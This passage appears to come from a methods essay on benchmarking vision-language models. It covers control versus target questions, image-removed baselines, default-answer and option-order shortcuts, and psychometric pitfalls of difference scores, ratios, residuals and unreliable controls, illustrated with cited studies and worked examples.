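When a model answers the target question correctly, the natural conclusion is that it has the skill. The control result adds little, because the model must have met the shared demands somehow, whatever it scores on a separate question about them. The two results together cannot rule out that the model answered without using the image, or that it used a shortcut like that of the fine-tuned networks in *The 3D-PC*.

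In the Rotating Figure Task, o4-mini probably used a shortcut on the left-or-right questions of Test 2. It scored about 86% at the smallest angles and 80% at the largest, but about 65% at the angles in between. If the researchers had tested only the smallest and largest angles, those scores and its 98% on the matching control question would have seemed to show that it had the target skill.

The researchers suspect that the model applies a simple rule, such as swapping left and right when the person's viewpoint is opposite its own. That rule works near 180° but not when the person faces sideways. Test 3 supports this suspicion because it requires a model to both swap the sides and invert the symbol, and o4-mini scored only 28% at the largest angles. To tell a skill from a shortcut, a designer needs pictures in which the two lead to different answers.

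### Control low, target high

If a model passes the target but fails the control, something is usually wrong with one of the questions, because the target is supposed to require everything the control does. Either the model can answer the target without the information the control checks, or the control is difficult in a way the target isn't.

The model o4-mini averaged about 90% on whether the person could see the symbol (Test 1), against 77% on wall colours (Control 2), even with the corner trials excluded. After rescaling for the different numbers of options, the scores are still about 80 and 70. The gap may be due to an arrow that the researchers drew on every person to mark the line of sight, after models in a pilot had failed to tell which way people were facing. A model can check whether the arrow points towards the symbol without working out which wall lies beyond it. If this explains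 the gap, Control 2 demands more than Test 1, and a low score on Control 2 is a poor reason to dismiss a high score on Test 1.

Kanade and Ganu (2025, *Do You See Me*) found that models can answer correctly even when they misperceive the picture. They paired puzzles from IQ-style tests with simple questions about the same 150 images, such as how many triangles a figure contained. Several models solved a puzzle but failed the simple question about the same image. Kanade and Ganu then read the written reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had the best puzzle score of these models at 41%. It had misperceived something in the picture in 29% of its correct solutions, about 18 of 62.

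Some of those 18 may be lucky guesses. In others, the model may have made a mistake about a detail that did not affect the solution. Changing that detail would help distinguish the two cases. If the correct solution changes but the model's answer does not, the earlier success was probably luck.

### One image at a time

All four combinations describe averages, which don't show the individual images a model failed on. Suppose a model answers a control question and a target question about each of 100 images, and each question has four possible answers.

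| | Target right | Target wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control right | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Control wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The model averages 85% on the control and 45% on the target. Those averages would also fit a table with 30 or 45 images in the top left cell. With 30, the model would get the target right on every image where it failed the control, which would suggest a faulty control. With 45, it would never get the target right after failing the control, as expected if the target depends on what the control checks.

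In the actual table, target accuracy is 47% where the control is right (40 of 85) and 33% where it is wrong (5 of 15). Failures on the control can explain at most 10 of the 55 target errors, because the other 45 occurred where the control was right. If the model answered the target question as accurately on the 15 images as on the 85, its target score would rise only from 45 to 47.

The 14-point gap between 47% and 33% is weak evidence that control errors matter, because it is a difference of only two images. At 47%, the model would have got 7 of the 15 right instead of 5, and guessing alone would get about 4. Asking each question several times, as Guo and colleagues did, also helps, because a single lucky answer puts an image in the wrong cell.

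*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this item-by-item approach to two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The control asks the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. For some datasets, a second check replaces the picture with a correct description to test whether the model can reason its way to the answer. If the boxes are wrong, a wrong answer counts as a failure to see. If the boxes are right but the model also fails with the description, it counts as a failure to think. If the model passes both checks, the error counts as "seen, not used".

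One dataset asks counting questions about edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the pictures and gave the right count for 4.2%. For 26.5% of the pictures, it drew the right number of boxes but gave the wrong count, so when its boxes were right, its answer was wrong more than nine times in ten. The two low averages alone would suggest poor vision, because they don't show how often this happened.

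A right number of boxes can be an accident, so Ding and colleagues also compare each edited picture with its original. They take the pairs in which the model's own boxes differ between the two pictures and measure how often its answer differs too:

use = pairs in which both the boxes and the answer change / pairs in which the boxes change

If the boxes change in 50 pairs and the answer changes in 40 of them, use is 80%. The measure needs no answer key, and a model that always answers "four legs" scores 0%. But it counts any change of answer, including a change to another wrong number.

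Use was 92.2% for Qwen and 78.0% for InternVL on photographs from which an editor had removed an object, but only 10.9% and 24.6% on the edited pictures of familiar things. A cruder check, replacing those pictures with plain grey ones, would have missed this low use because it changed 94.6% of Qwen's answers. The answers depended on the picture mainly because seeing a pig prompted the usual answer about pigs.

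Putting each model's boxes into the prompt before the question raised use on the edited pictures to about 61% for Qwen and 62% for InternVL. With sharper images, Qwen's accuracy rose from 8.1% to 29.8%, while InternVL, whose boxes were seldom right, did not improve. In the photographs with removed objects, Qwen sometimes drew a box where the missing object had been. In those cases, it was right 46.7% of the time when it answered directly and never when its boxes came first. As in the Director Task, the control changed the target answer, here because mistakes in the boxes carried over into it.

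Ding and colleagues call a correct answer with a wrong box "right without seeing", but that label is too strong for at least one result. On questions about small objects in large images, InternVL answered 52.9% correctly but placed only 0.5% of its boxes correctly. It answered 35.1% correctly without any image, so it was getting some information from the image. With sharper images, its answer accuracy rose to 69.6%, while its box accuracy rose only to 2.1%. InternVL is probably bad at drawing boxes around small objects, which would mean this control tests the ability to draw boxes as well as the ability to see.

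## Checking that the answers depend on the image

A control question about the same image cannot show that a model looked at the image, because the model may answer both questions from their wording or the order of the options. Suppose the red mug is nearer the camera in 95 of 100 photographs, and the doll can see it in 55. A model that never receives the photographs and always answers "red" then scores 95 on the control and 55 on the target, the same scores as the model that seemed to see well but lack perspective taking.

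Balancing the answers removes this cue, but the wording may contain others that the designers overlooked. In the image-removed check, the model answers the target question without the image, which tests for all of these cues at once.

### Running the check

The evaluator scores the model with the images and then without them, keeping the questions, options and scoring the same. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, does this and also tests the model with the image and any answer options but no question.

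Next, the evaluator compares the score without images to the chance level and to the full score. A model that gets 90% of two-option questions right with images and 50% without them depends on the images. If it gets 88% without them, the images add almost nothing. Finally, the evaluator counts how often the model gave each answer without images, since 50% can come from random guessing or from answering "red" every time. The control question needs the same check, because success on a control that models can answer without the image doesn't show that they can find the mugs.

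Evaluators can leave out the image or replace it with a blank or wrong one. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, used a random image from the same benchmark, on the grounds that models may react unpredictably to blanks. But a wrong image can mislead a model that uses the image to answer. On counting questions about photographs from the COCO dataset, the models they tested scored 4% with the right question and a wrong image, compared with 22% when the question was also replaced with a wrong one. With the right question, the models had probably counted the objects in the wrong image.

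The prompt also affects the score. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. A check that announces the missing image can therefore miss cues that the model uses in the ordinary test. With an unchanged prompt, though, a model may reply that it has no image. Such replies count as wrong answers and can push its score below chance, so evaluators should count them separately. They were not usual among the leading models of late 2025, which on average confidently described details of missing images more than 60% of the time.

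### What the default answers reveal

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. It then replaced each image with a plain grey one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model chose between two opposite directions, so chance is 50%.

| Directions | With image | Grey image |
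|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model needed the image to answer questions about left and right, but not about above and below. On depth, it did worse with the image than without it, which suggests that it detected depth but reported it the wrong way round. Rewording the question as "closer" or "farther" left the score below chance, at 33%. If this depth question had been used as a control, its score would have suggested that the model could not see depth. Tests with black, noisy, scrambled and mismatched images led to the same three conclusions.

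Liao and colleagues attribute the above-or-below score to a habit of answering "above". The model got about 99% of the "above" questions right and 40% of the "below" ones, and the grey-image scores imply nearly the same split. But a model that always answered "above" would get none of the "below" questions right. The wording probably helped too, since a model can guess that a rug is lower than a lamp without seeing the image.

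Default answers can also distort the drop in score when images are removed. In tests of 3D reasoning from October 2026, models answered questions about pictures of objects built from coloured blocks. Without the pictures, three open models answered "no" to every question about whether colours were connected and "3" to every question about the number of visible floors. Those answers were right 51% and 43% of the time. With the pictures, the models scored 61% to 72% on floors but only 53% to 61% on connected colours, so most of the connected-colours score required no image.

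Another question in these tests was whether an object had a column taller than a given height. The correct answer was "no" for 77% of the objects. Without pictures, Qwen3.5-27B defaulted to "no" and fell from 89.6% to 77%, while Gemma4-31B defaulted to "yes" and fell from 83% to 23%. Gemma's larger drop therefore doesn't show that it relied more on the pictures. A fairer baseline for both models is 77%, the score of the best constant answer. With pictures, Qwen beat it by about 13 points and Gemma by 6.

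A model can get a perfect score from the order of the options alone. For a block-counting question, the researchers deliberately put the right answer third in every list of five options. Gemma scored 78% with pictures. Without them, it scored 100% by always choosing the third option. When it had to write the number itself, it scored 35% with pictures and 0% without. Shuffling the options prevents a model from relying on their order.

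### How much of a score remains without the image

Madaan and colleagues examined 23 benchmarks of questions about images, using the majority answer of three open models from 2024. They measured how much better the models did when the question was right and the image wrong than when both were wrong. The gain was 11 points on MMMU (college-level questions), 17.5 on ScienceQA, 26 on GQA (reasoning about everyday scenes) and 35 on AI2D (questions about diagrams).

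Models could also often answer from the image without the right question. Given the right image and a wrong question, they beat the same baseline by 41 points on MMBench, presumably because only one of the options fitted the picture. Only four of the 23 benchmarks mostly required both the image and the question.

One of those four was built from COCO photographs, and its questions about relative location were an exception. On these, the models scored 54% with a wrong image, compared with 32% when the question was wrong too. The average didn't show this because the very low counting score pulled it down. A control for perspective taking might ask about relative location, so each type of question needs its own check.

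Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks. This ratio overstates how well the models do without images because it includes lucky guesses. On a set of five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its score. When both scores are rescaled so that random guessing earns zero, it kept 52.5%, which is still a large share.

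Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. On three benchmarks, this left about a quarter of the questions and changed the ranking of three models on two of them. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter also discards many questions that do require the image. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, which can push scores below chance. GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on a microscopy benchmark where guessing gives 20%. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

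### The study of physical transformations

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the image-removed check with matched videos. They tested conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a different glass or spreading out a row of coins does not change the amount. Their benchmark has 192 videos in which the amount stays the same, divided equally among number, length, volume and size. In 192 matched videos, the amount changes, for instance because someone adds a coin or leaves some of the water in the first glass. Models see frames from a video and choose from three answers: the amounts are the same, or one or the other is larger.

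Luo and colleagues call the second set controls, but both sets contain the same questions and require the same skill. The second set is closer to CompoSET's edited pictures than to a control task.

Six people averaged 98%, while the 112 models scored between 20% and 69%. Guessing would score 33%. Models that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed (r = −0.51). InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, a very small model, scored 96% when the amount stayed the same and 2% when it changed, which is close to the result of always answering "same".

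The team then gave 62 of the models white frames in one test and no frames in another. It counted "same" as the right answer in both tests, so "accuracy" is the share of "same" answers. With white frames, 85.7% of the answers that had been "same" with real frames stayed "same", and 71.5% and 75.4% of the two kinds of "different" answer changed to "same". With no frames, the figures were 73.7%, 69.1% and 68.2%.

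The paper's text gives 85.7% as the accuracy on videos where the amount stays the same. That cannot be right, because the two sets have identical prompts once the frames are white, and the models could not have answered them so differently. The figure's caption, which sorts the answers by what the model had said before, fits better. Even so, between 71% and 86% of all answers to white frames must have been "same". With real frames, the models answered "same" on only about 60% of the videos where it was correct, so the real frames often led them away from a default answer that was correct.

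The matched sets also show which models must have used the frames. A model that ignores the frames answers "same" equally often on both sets, so it cannot average more than 50% across them. Nineteen of the 112 models averaged more than 50%, several of them only barely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 94% on one set and 44% on the other. All the leading models in the study date from 2025, so these scores do not describe current models.

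Luo and colleagues also measure how often a model gets both videos in a pair right, and they treat 33.3% as chance. Only three models exceeded that. But a model guessing independently on each video would get both right only 11% of the time, and 27 models did better than that.

### Reading the correlation with image-removed scores

Across the 62 models, those that answered "same" more often when shown white frames tended to be more accurate on the videos where the amount stays the same. This correlation is 0.578 in one appendix and 0.678 in the next. Both figures cover the same 62 models, so at least one is wrong, but the paper doesn't make clear which. The correlation with the no-frames test is 0.475 in both appendices.

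The team repeated the tests on ten models with an added "I don't know" option and found correlations of 0.591 and 0.362. They report p < 0.0001 for both, but with ten data points the p values would be about 0.07 and 0.30. Either the calculation used more than one data point per model or the reported p values are wrong.

The main correlation, between models' default answers and their scores, is 0.578 in one version and 0.678 in the other. Default answers therefore account statistically for a third of the variation in scores in the first version and 46% in the second. A ranking by these scores partly reflects how readily models answer "same", whatever the video shows.

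Even a perfect correlation between scores with and without images would not prove that the correct answers come from the text. If three models score 40, 50 and 60 without images and 70, 80 and 90 with them, the correlation is 1, yet each model gains 30 points from the images. General competence could produce that pattern, since a stronger model may be better both at guessing from the wording and at interpreting images.

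A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when given it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested the equivalent for text, in tasks about what one passage implies about another. The researchers took examples that a model could solve from part of the text and edited the rest so that the right answer changed. Models given the full text still used the edited part, despite the strong cue in the unedited part. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to each question with and without the image, but treats the result only as indirect evidence, because the output does not show what the model relied on.

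In the conservation study, the videos in which the amount changes show more clearly than the correlation whether a model's answers depend on the image. InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% and 94% when "same" was the correct answer, but 2% and 44% when the amount changed and "same" was wrong. Answering "same" by default explains nearly all of InternVL's success but only part of Gemini's.

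### Shortcuts that the check misses

A model that scores at chance without the image may still be using a shortcut, because some shortcuts need both the image and the question. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated the problem by hiding half of a code for the answer in each of two sentences. Neither sentence alone revealed the answer, but a model that read both could score 100% without understanding either. In the mug example, a model that always named the mug nearer the doll would drop to chance without the photograph, even though it had never worked out what the doll could see.

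Removing the whole image also doesn't show how much of it a model needs. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, 2026) removed much of the image information from a widely used test of whether models report objects that are not there. Scores barely fell, although the models did use what they saw. Likewise, a model could need the photograph to answer the doll question but use only a rough impression of where things are and miss the box altogether.

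## Combining the two scores into one measure of the skill

Once designers have matched the two questions and checked that both depend on the image, they may want a single number for each model's target skill. Ideally, this number would stay the same when a model improves at everything except the target skill. There are three common ways to compute it:

difference = target − control

ratio = target / control

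residual = target − the target score predicted from the control

Regression fits a straight line to the scores of all the tested models, and this line gives the predicted target score for each control score. A positive residual means that a model scored higher on the target than its control score predicted.

Suppose four models each answer 100 control questions and 100 target questions about dolls and mugs, with two options per question. The models average 75 on the control and 60 on the target. The best-fitting line passes through these averages and rises by 0.6 target points for each control point.

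| Model | Control | Target | Difference | Ratio | Predicted target | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | −8 | 0.87 | 51 | +1 |
| B | 70 | 53 | −17 | 0.76 | 57 | −4 |
| C | 80 | 68 | −12 | 0.85 | 63 | +5 |
| D | 90 | 67 | −23 | 0.74 | 69 | −2 |

The difference and the ratio both rank A first, although its target score is barely above the 50 it would get by guessing. A's score drops little from the control to the target because its control score is already low. The residual ranks C first. The difference assumes that target scores rise by one point for each extra point on the control, but among these models they rise by only 0.6, so subtraction penalises models with high control scores.

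Residuals, however, depend on which other models the researchers tested. Adding a fifth model would change the fitted line and every model's residual. If all the models were equally bad at perspective taking, their residuals would all be near zero and would not reveal the weakness, but their difference scores would still show a large drop from control to target.

### Correcting for guessing

Lucky guesses raise both scores, and they raise low scores most. The usual correction is the rescaling already used to compare questions with different numbers of options. With p for the share of right answers and g for the chance level, it is:

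corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

The formula assumes that a model either answers a question correctly without guessing or picks an option at random. If it answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing, then p = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives the corrected score.

For the four models, the corrected control scores are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the corrected target scores are 4%, 6%, 36% and 34%. The ratios of target to control become 0.20, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.43, so A drops from first place to third and C moves to first. The differences and residuals all double, so their rankings don't change.

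Suppose a model must first meet the shared demands and then apply the skill, and guesses whenever either step fails. The corrected control score is then the share of pictures in which the model meets the shared demands, and the corrected ratio is the share of those pictures in which it also applies the skill successfully. In the earlier example of two equally skilled models, one scored 90 on the control and 70 on the target, and the other scored 70 and 60. Subtracting the target score from the control score made the second model look more skilled, but the corrected ratios are 40/80 and 20/40, which both equal 0.5.

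But the ratio is very noisy when the control score is near chance. Model A's ratio of 0.20 comes from dividing 4% by 20%, and with 100 questions per task its standard error is about 0.5. A researcher can learn almost nothing about A's skill from this ratio, so it is best to calculate ratios only for models that score well above chance on the control.

The correction also fails when wrong answers are not random guesses. Imagine three models that can each work out the doll's view in 40% of a set of four-option questions:

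- One guesses at random on the rest. It scores 55%, which the formula correctly turns into 40%.
- Another can always rule out one wrong option before guessing. It scores 60%, which becomes 47%.
- A third answers from the camera's viewpoint whenever it cannot work out the doll's, and that answer is always wrong. It scores 40%, which becomes 20%.

The third case is a particular risk in tests of perspective taking, because the camera's view is often one of the wrong options. If the control has no equally tempting wrong option, the correction will exaggerate the model's deficit on the target. Researchers can check for this by counting how often a model picks each wrong option. Random guesses would be spread about evenly, so if most errors fall on one option, the formula does not apply.

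### One general ability, two different scores

All three measures can indicate a difference in skill where none exists if the two tasks differ in discriminating power, which is how strongly a test's scores separate better from worse test-takers. Baron and Treiman listed this as the first of their three problems.

Suppose there is no separate skill of perspective taking, and a single general ability x produces both scores. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1, gives the share of right answers:

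logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

control = logistic(x + 3)

target = logistic(x)

Adding 3 makes the control easier. For simplicity, the models write their own answers and cannot score by guessing. The table shows five models that differ only in x, with their residuals from a line fitted to all five.

| General ability x | Control | Target | Difference | Ratio | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
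| −3 | 50.0% | 4.7% | −45.3 | 0.09 | +10.2 |
| −1.5 | 81.8% | 18.2% | −63.5 | 0.22 | −25.1 |
| 0 | 95.3% | 50.0% | −45.3 | 0.52 | −14.0 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 73.1% | −25.1 | 0.74 | +4.6 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95.3% | −4.5 | 0.95 | +24.3 |

When general ability, x, rises from 0 to 1, the control score rises by 2.9 points and the target score by 23.1. The difference score therefore rises by about 20 points, which makes the second model seem much better at perspective taking, although only its general ability is higher. The ratio also rises steadily with x, so it ranks the models by general ability. The residuals vary by almost 50 points because a straight line does not fit the curved relationship between the two scores.

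Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, found that when questions are equally discriminating, a test separates test-takers near a given level of ability better if its questions have the right difficulty for that level than if their difficulty is mixed. In the example, the control suits models with x near −3 and the target suits models with x near 0, so the error is reversed among very weak models. From x = −4 to x = −3, the control score rises from 26.9% to 50.0% and the target score only from 1.8% to 4.7%, so the stronger model appears to be worse at perspective taking.

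In this invented case, converting the scores to log-odds solves the problem. The log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverse the logistic function, giving x + 3 for the control and x for the target. The difference is then −3 for every model, which correctly implies that none of them has more or less of a separate skill than the others. Real scores may not follow the logistic curve, however. Log-odds also exaggerate noise near the ceiling, where going from 98 to 99 right answers out of 100 counts for about as much as going from 50 to 67.

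### Matching the tasks in a reference group

Schizophrenia researchers met this problem early. Several dozen studies a year reported that patients had a greater deficit in one ability than in another, but Chapman and Chapman argued that differences in the tests' discriminating power made most of these findings hard to interpret. They pointed out that the less able group, here the patients, will show a larger deficit on the more reliable of two tests.

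Chapman and Chapman recommend matching the two tasks before comparing the groups. The tasks should have the same reliability, the same shape of score distribution, and the same mean, variance and distribution of question difficulty. They recommend using only healthy people for the matching. If patients were included, researchers might make the target task easier to compensate for the patients' deficit, which could hide the deficit they are looking for.

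In the example of the doll and the mugs, a designer could choose a reference group of models and make the depth question harder by placing the mugs at nearly the same distance from the camera. Suppose the reference models then average 70% on both tasks, with the same spread and reliability. If a new model scores 70% on the control and 55% on the target, a harder target task is no longer a good explanation for the gap.

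Matching the averages is not enough. Suppose a model with general ability x scores logistic(x) on the control task and logistic(2x) on the target task. Both scores are 50% at x = 0. At x = 1, they are 73.1% and 88.1%, so the more able model again appears to have extra skill at perspective taking.

The main objection to this remedy is that changing a task's difficulty can change what it measures. Placing the mugs at nearly the same distance could match the scores, but the control would then test fine depth judgement, which the doll question does not require. Keeping only the easiest doll questions could also match the scores, but most of them may show the doll facing the same way as the camera. A model can answer those without taking another viewpoint, so the target would no longer measure perspective taking.

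A match may also hold only in the group used to make it. Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition*, stress that the reliability and discriminating power of a test's scores depend on the population that takes it. They studied the AX-CPT, in which people give one response to the letter X if it follows an A and another in all other cases. Scores on this task correlated with memory scores at 0.21 to 0.49 in 89 people with schizophrenia, but only at 0.00 to 0.30 in 117 healthy people. The healthy group was more accurate and its scores varied less, which alone could weaken the correlations, so the difference may not mean that the two abilities are more closely linked in schizophrenia. Similarly, newer models may score at the ceiling on a control that was matched to its target on older models.

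Some researchers leave the tasks as they are and check afterwards whether their discriminating power was similar. The usual index is true-score variance, the variance of the scores multiplied by their reliability. A test with a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.8 has a true-score variance of 80.

*Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* used the index in a study of people in their first episode of schizophrenia. It compared the AX-CPT with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red". The two tasks had similar true-score variances overall, 64.30 and 69.98, but on the trials most likely to reveal a deficit, the variances were 2.74 for the AX-CPT and 15.76 for the Stroop task. By this index, the patients should have shown a larger deficit on the Stroop task. Their deficit was specific to the AX-CPT, so the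 mismatch in variance cannot explain it.

The index is less convincing in *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, which compared a verbal memory task with a spatial one. The average value was 33.36 for the verbal task and 49.25 for the spatial task, almost 50% higher. The study treated the tasks as equally sensitive because this difference was not statistically significant, but it had only 24 participants and the result was close to significance (p ≈ 0.07).

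True-score variance may also be a poor index of discriminating power. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) simulated two groups taking many free-response and forced-choice tests that varied in difficulty, reliability, variance and number of questions. Because the simulation set everyone's ability, it could compare true-score variance with an ideal index of discriminating power. True-score variance explained only about 10% of the variation in that index, so two tests with equal true-score variance may still separate test-takers very differently. In a doctoral thesis, DeFreitas (2015) examined the Chapmans' claims mathematically and found that a structural equation model could support valid conclusions about a specific deficit. Such a model uses several scores to estimate abilities that no single score measures perfectly.

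Vision researchers sometimes avoid matching separate tasks by changing one feature of the stimulus. Yoon, Sheremata and colleagues (2013), in *Windows to the soul*, describe an experiment on how strong the contrast of a striped patch appears. A surrounding area with high contrast makes the patch look fainter, and the effect is greatest when the stripes in both run in the same direction. The instructions and the response are the same for every direction, so a general weakness is less likely to explain differences between conditions. The Rotating Figure Task likewise keeps the question the same and varies the angle between the two viewpoints. But the result is still a comparison between two conditions, which can be noisier than either score alone.

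### Why the difference is noisier than either score

Subtracting one score from another removes the real differences that they share, but not the noise, because the noise in each score is largely independent. If the two scores have equal variances and correlate at r, then:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose the target and control scores each have a variance of 100 across models and a reliability of 0.9, and their correlation is 0.8. In each score, 90 units of variance come from real differences and 10 from noise. The difference score has a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40, of which 20 is noise, so its reliability is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for each original score. If the correlation were 0.9, the difference would be all noise. When the correlation is weak, subtraction lowers reliability only slightly, but there is also little shared variation to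 remove.

AI researchers can reduce this noise more easily than psychologists because they can ask a model thousands of questions. Suppose that models' true control and target scores each have a standard deviation of 9 points and correlate at 0.9. If scores are near 70%, the reliability of the difference rises from about 0.28 with 100 questions per task to about 0.79 with 1,000.

Comparing a model's scores on two separate halves of the 100 questions is a better way to measure reliability than running all 100 twice. It would reveal more of the noise, because a model that sees the same questions again may repeat its lucky guesses and appear perfectly reliable.

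In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) measured the problem in seven well-known psychology tasks. Across three studies, groups of 50, 62 and 42 students did the tasks twice, about three weeks apart. In one of these, the flanker task, they indicated the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows above and below it. People respond more slowly when the other arrows point the opposite way, and researchers use that delay to measure self-control.

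Four of the other tasks (Stroop, Posner, SNARC and Navon) also compare reaction times in an easier and a harder condition. In the Posner task, a cue indicates, correctly or incorrectly, where a target will appear. In the SNARC task, people respond to small and large numbers with the left or right hand. In the Navon task, they identify either a large letter or the small letters that form it. The table gives the reliability of the reaction times in each condition and of the difference between them.

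| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, first study | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Flanker, second study | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Stroop, first study | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Posner | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SNARC | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Navon, small letters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Navon, large letters | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0 |

The remaining two tasks, go/no-go and stop-signal, measure how well people hold back a response. The go/no-go error rate, which involves no subtraction, had a reliability of 0.76 in both studies that used it.

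Subtraction often cut the total variance to a third or a quarter, but it did not raise the proportion that came from real differences between people, and usually lowered it. Some difference scores were unreliable even though they were precise. In the flanker task, the typical error in a person's delay was only 15 milliseconds, but people differed so little that even this error could change their ranking.

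A reliable difference score may still be a poor measure of a skill, as an exception in the same data shows. For errors on the small letters of the Navon task, the difference had a reliability of 0.82, higher than either condition alone. People made so few errors in the easier condition that subtracting them hardly changed the scores. The same will happen in a benchmark where every model scores 98 or 99 on the control. Its difference scores may be very reliable, but they will reflect general competence as much as the target scores do. Hedge and colleagues do not recommend dropping the baseline to gain reliability, because the aim is to measure a specific ability.

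Conversely, an unreliable difference can still be good evidence about the models as a whole. If 20 models all score about 30 points lower on the target than on the control, and their drops differ only by noise, the reliability of their difference scores is zero. Ranking the models by these scores would be meaningless, but the target is clearly much harder for all of them. *Psychometrics in experimental psychology* simulates a similar situation, in which every person improves after a learning experiment although their true scores do not differ.

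Comparisons between groups of models are more vulnerable. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, correct a common claim that poor reliability affects only comparisons between individuals. Noise does not bias the average gap between two groups in points, but it increases the spread within each group, so the gap looks smaller relative to that spread:

observed standardised gap = true standardised gap × √reliability

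Suppose open and commercial models truly differ by 0.8 standard deviations in perspective taking. If the reliability of the difference score is 0.5, the expected gap is 0.57. By the formulas in the paper, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the gap would need about 98 models instead of 49. The loss is greater if researchers form the groups by splitting models at the median of another noisy score, because this puts some models in the wrong group.

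Ratios and slopes can be as noisy as differences. Dunlap, Kennedy and colleagues calculated all three from four sets of psychology tasks in *Problems with individual difference measures based on some componential cognitive paradigms* (1989). The original scores were highly reliable and strongly correlated, but the derived scores had reliabilities near zero. A slope showing how fast accuracy falls as the doll turns away from the camera could also be unreliable.

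### Adjusting for a noisy control

The residual avoids the assumption that one control point is worth one target point, and Hedge and colleagues note that it can be more reliable than the difference. But regression removes only what the control score measures, so if the control is a noisy measure of general competence, some of that competence stays in the residual.

Suppose a benchmark has a depth control and two perspective tests, one with dolls and one with photographs of people. All three scores reflect a single general ability plus independent noise, and each pair correlates at c. The correlation between the two perspective tests after adjusting both for the control is:

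(c − c²) / (1 − c²) = c / (1 + c)

With c = 0.8, the adjusted correlation is 0.44. The two residuals correlate only because each still contains some of the same general ability, but a researcher who thought the control had removed all general competence would take the correlation as evidence of a separate perspective skill.

Making all three tests more reliable does not lower the adjusted correlation. At c = 0.98 it is 0.49, even though the adjustment leaves only 4% of the variance in each perspective score, compared with 36% at c = 0.8. The adjusted correlation falls when the control is much more reliable than the perspective tests. For example, it is 0.07 when the control has a reliability of 0.98 and the perspective tests stay at 0.8.

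Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the correlation (−0.02), but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, lowered it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a false link 92% of the time.

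They then calculated how often researchers would find a statistically significant effect where none existed, using a test meant to make this mistake 5% of the time. When the reliabilities were 0.4, the error rate ranged from 12% with 30 observations and strong correlations to 76% with 30,000 observations and weak ones. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, it ranged from 7% to 25%. Larger samples make the problem worse because they reduce random error but not the bias from the noisy control. In a benchmark study, each model is one observation, so testing more models would make a false finding more likely, while asking each model more control questions would make it less likely.

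Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a structural equation model, which estimates the noise in each measure and allows for it in the adjustment. They tried it on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Three traits, including extraversion, are essentially the same in both questionnaires. When they used ordinary regression, each questionnaire's version of a trait still seemed to predict something the other version did not for many kinds of behaviour. They almost never found this for those three traits when they used the structural model.

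The method works best with several measures of each ability. With only one measure of each, researchers can assume different reliabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. For agreeableness, both questionnaires independently predicted drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

A simpler version of this check works for the four models A to D, although four models are far too few to estimate a slope well. Noise in the control makes the regression line too shallow, and dividing its slope by the control's reliability corrects for this on average. If the reliability is 0.9, which is about what random error in 100 questions would give for these four scores, the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.67 and C still has the highest residual. At a reliability of 0.75, the slope is 0.8 and A and C tie for the highest residual. At 0.6, the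 slope is 1 and the ranking is the same as with the difference score, with A first. The choice between the difference and the residual can therefore depend on how noisy the control is.

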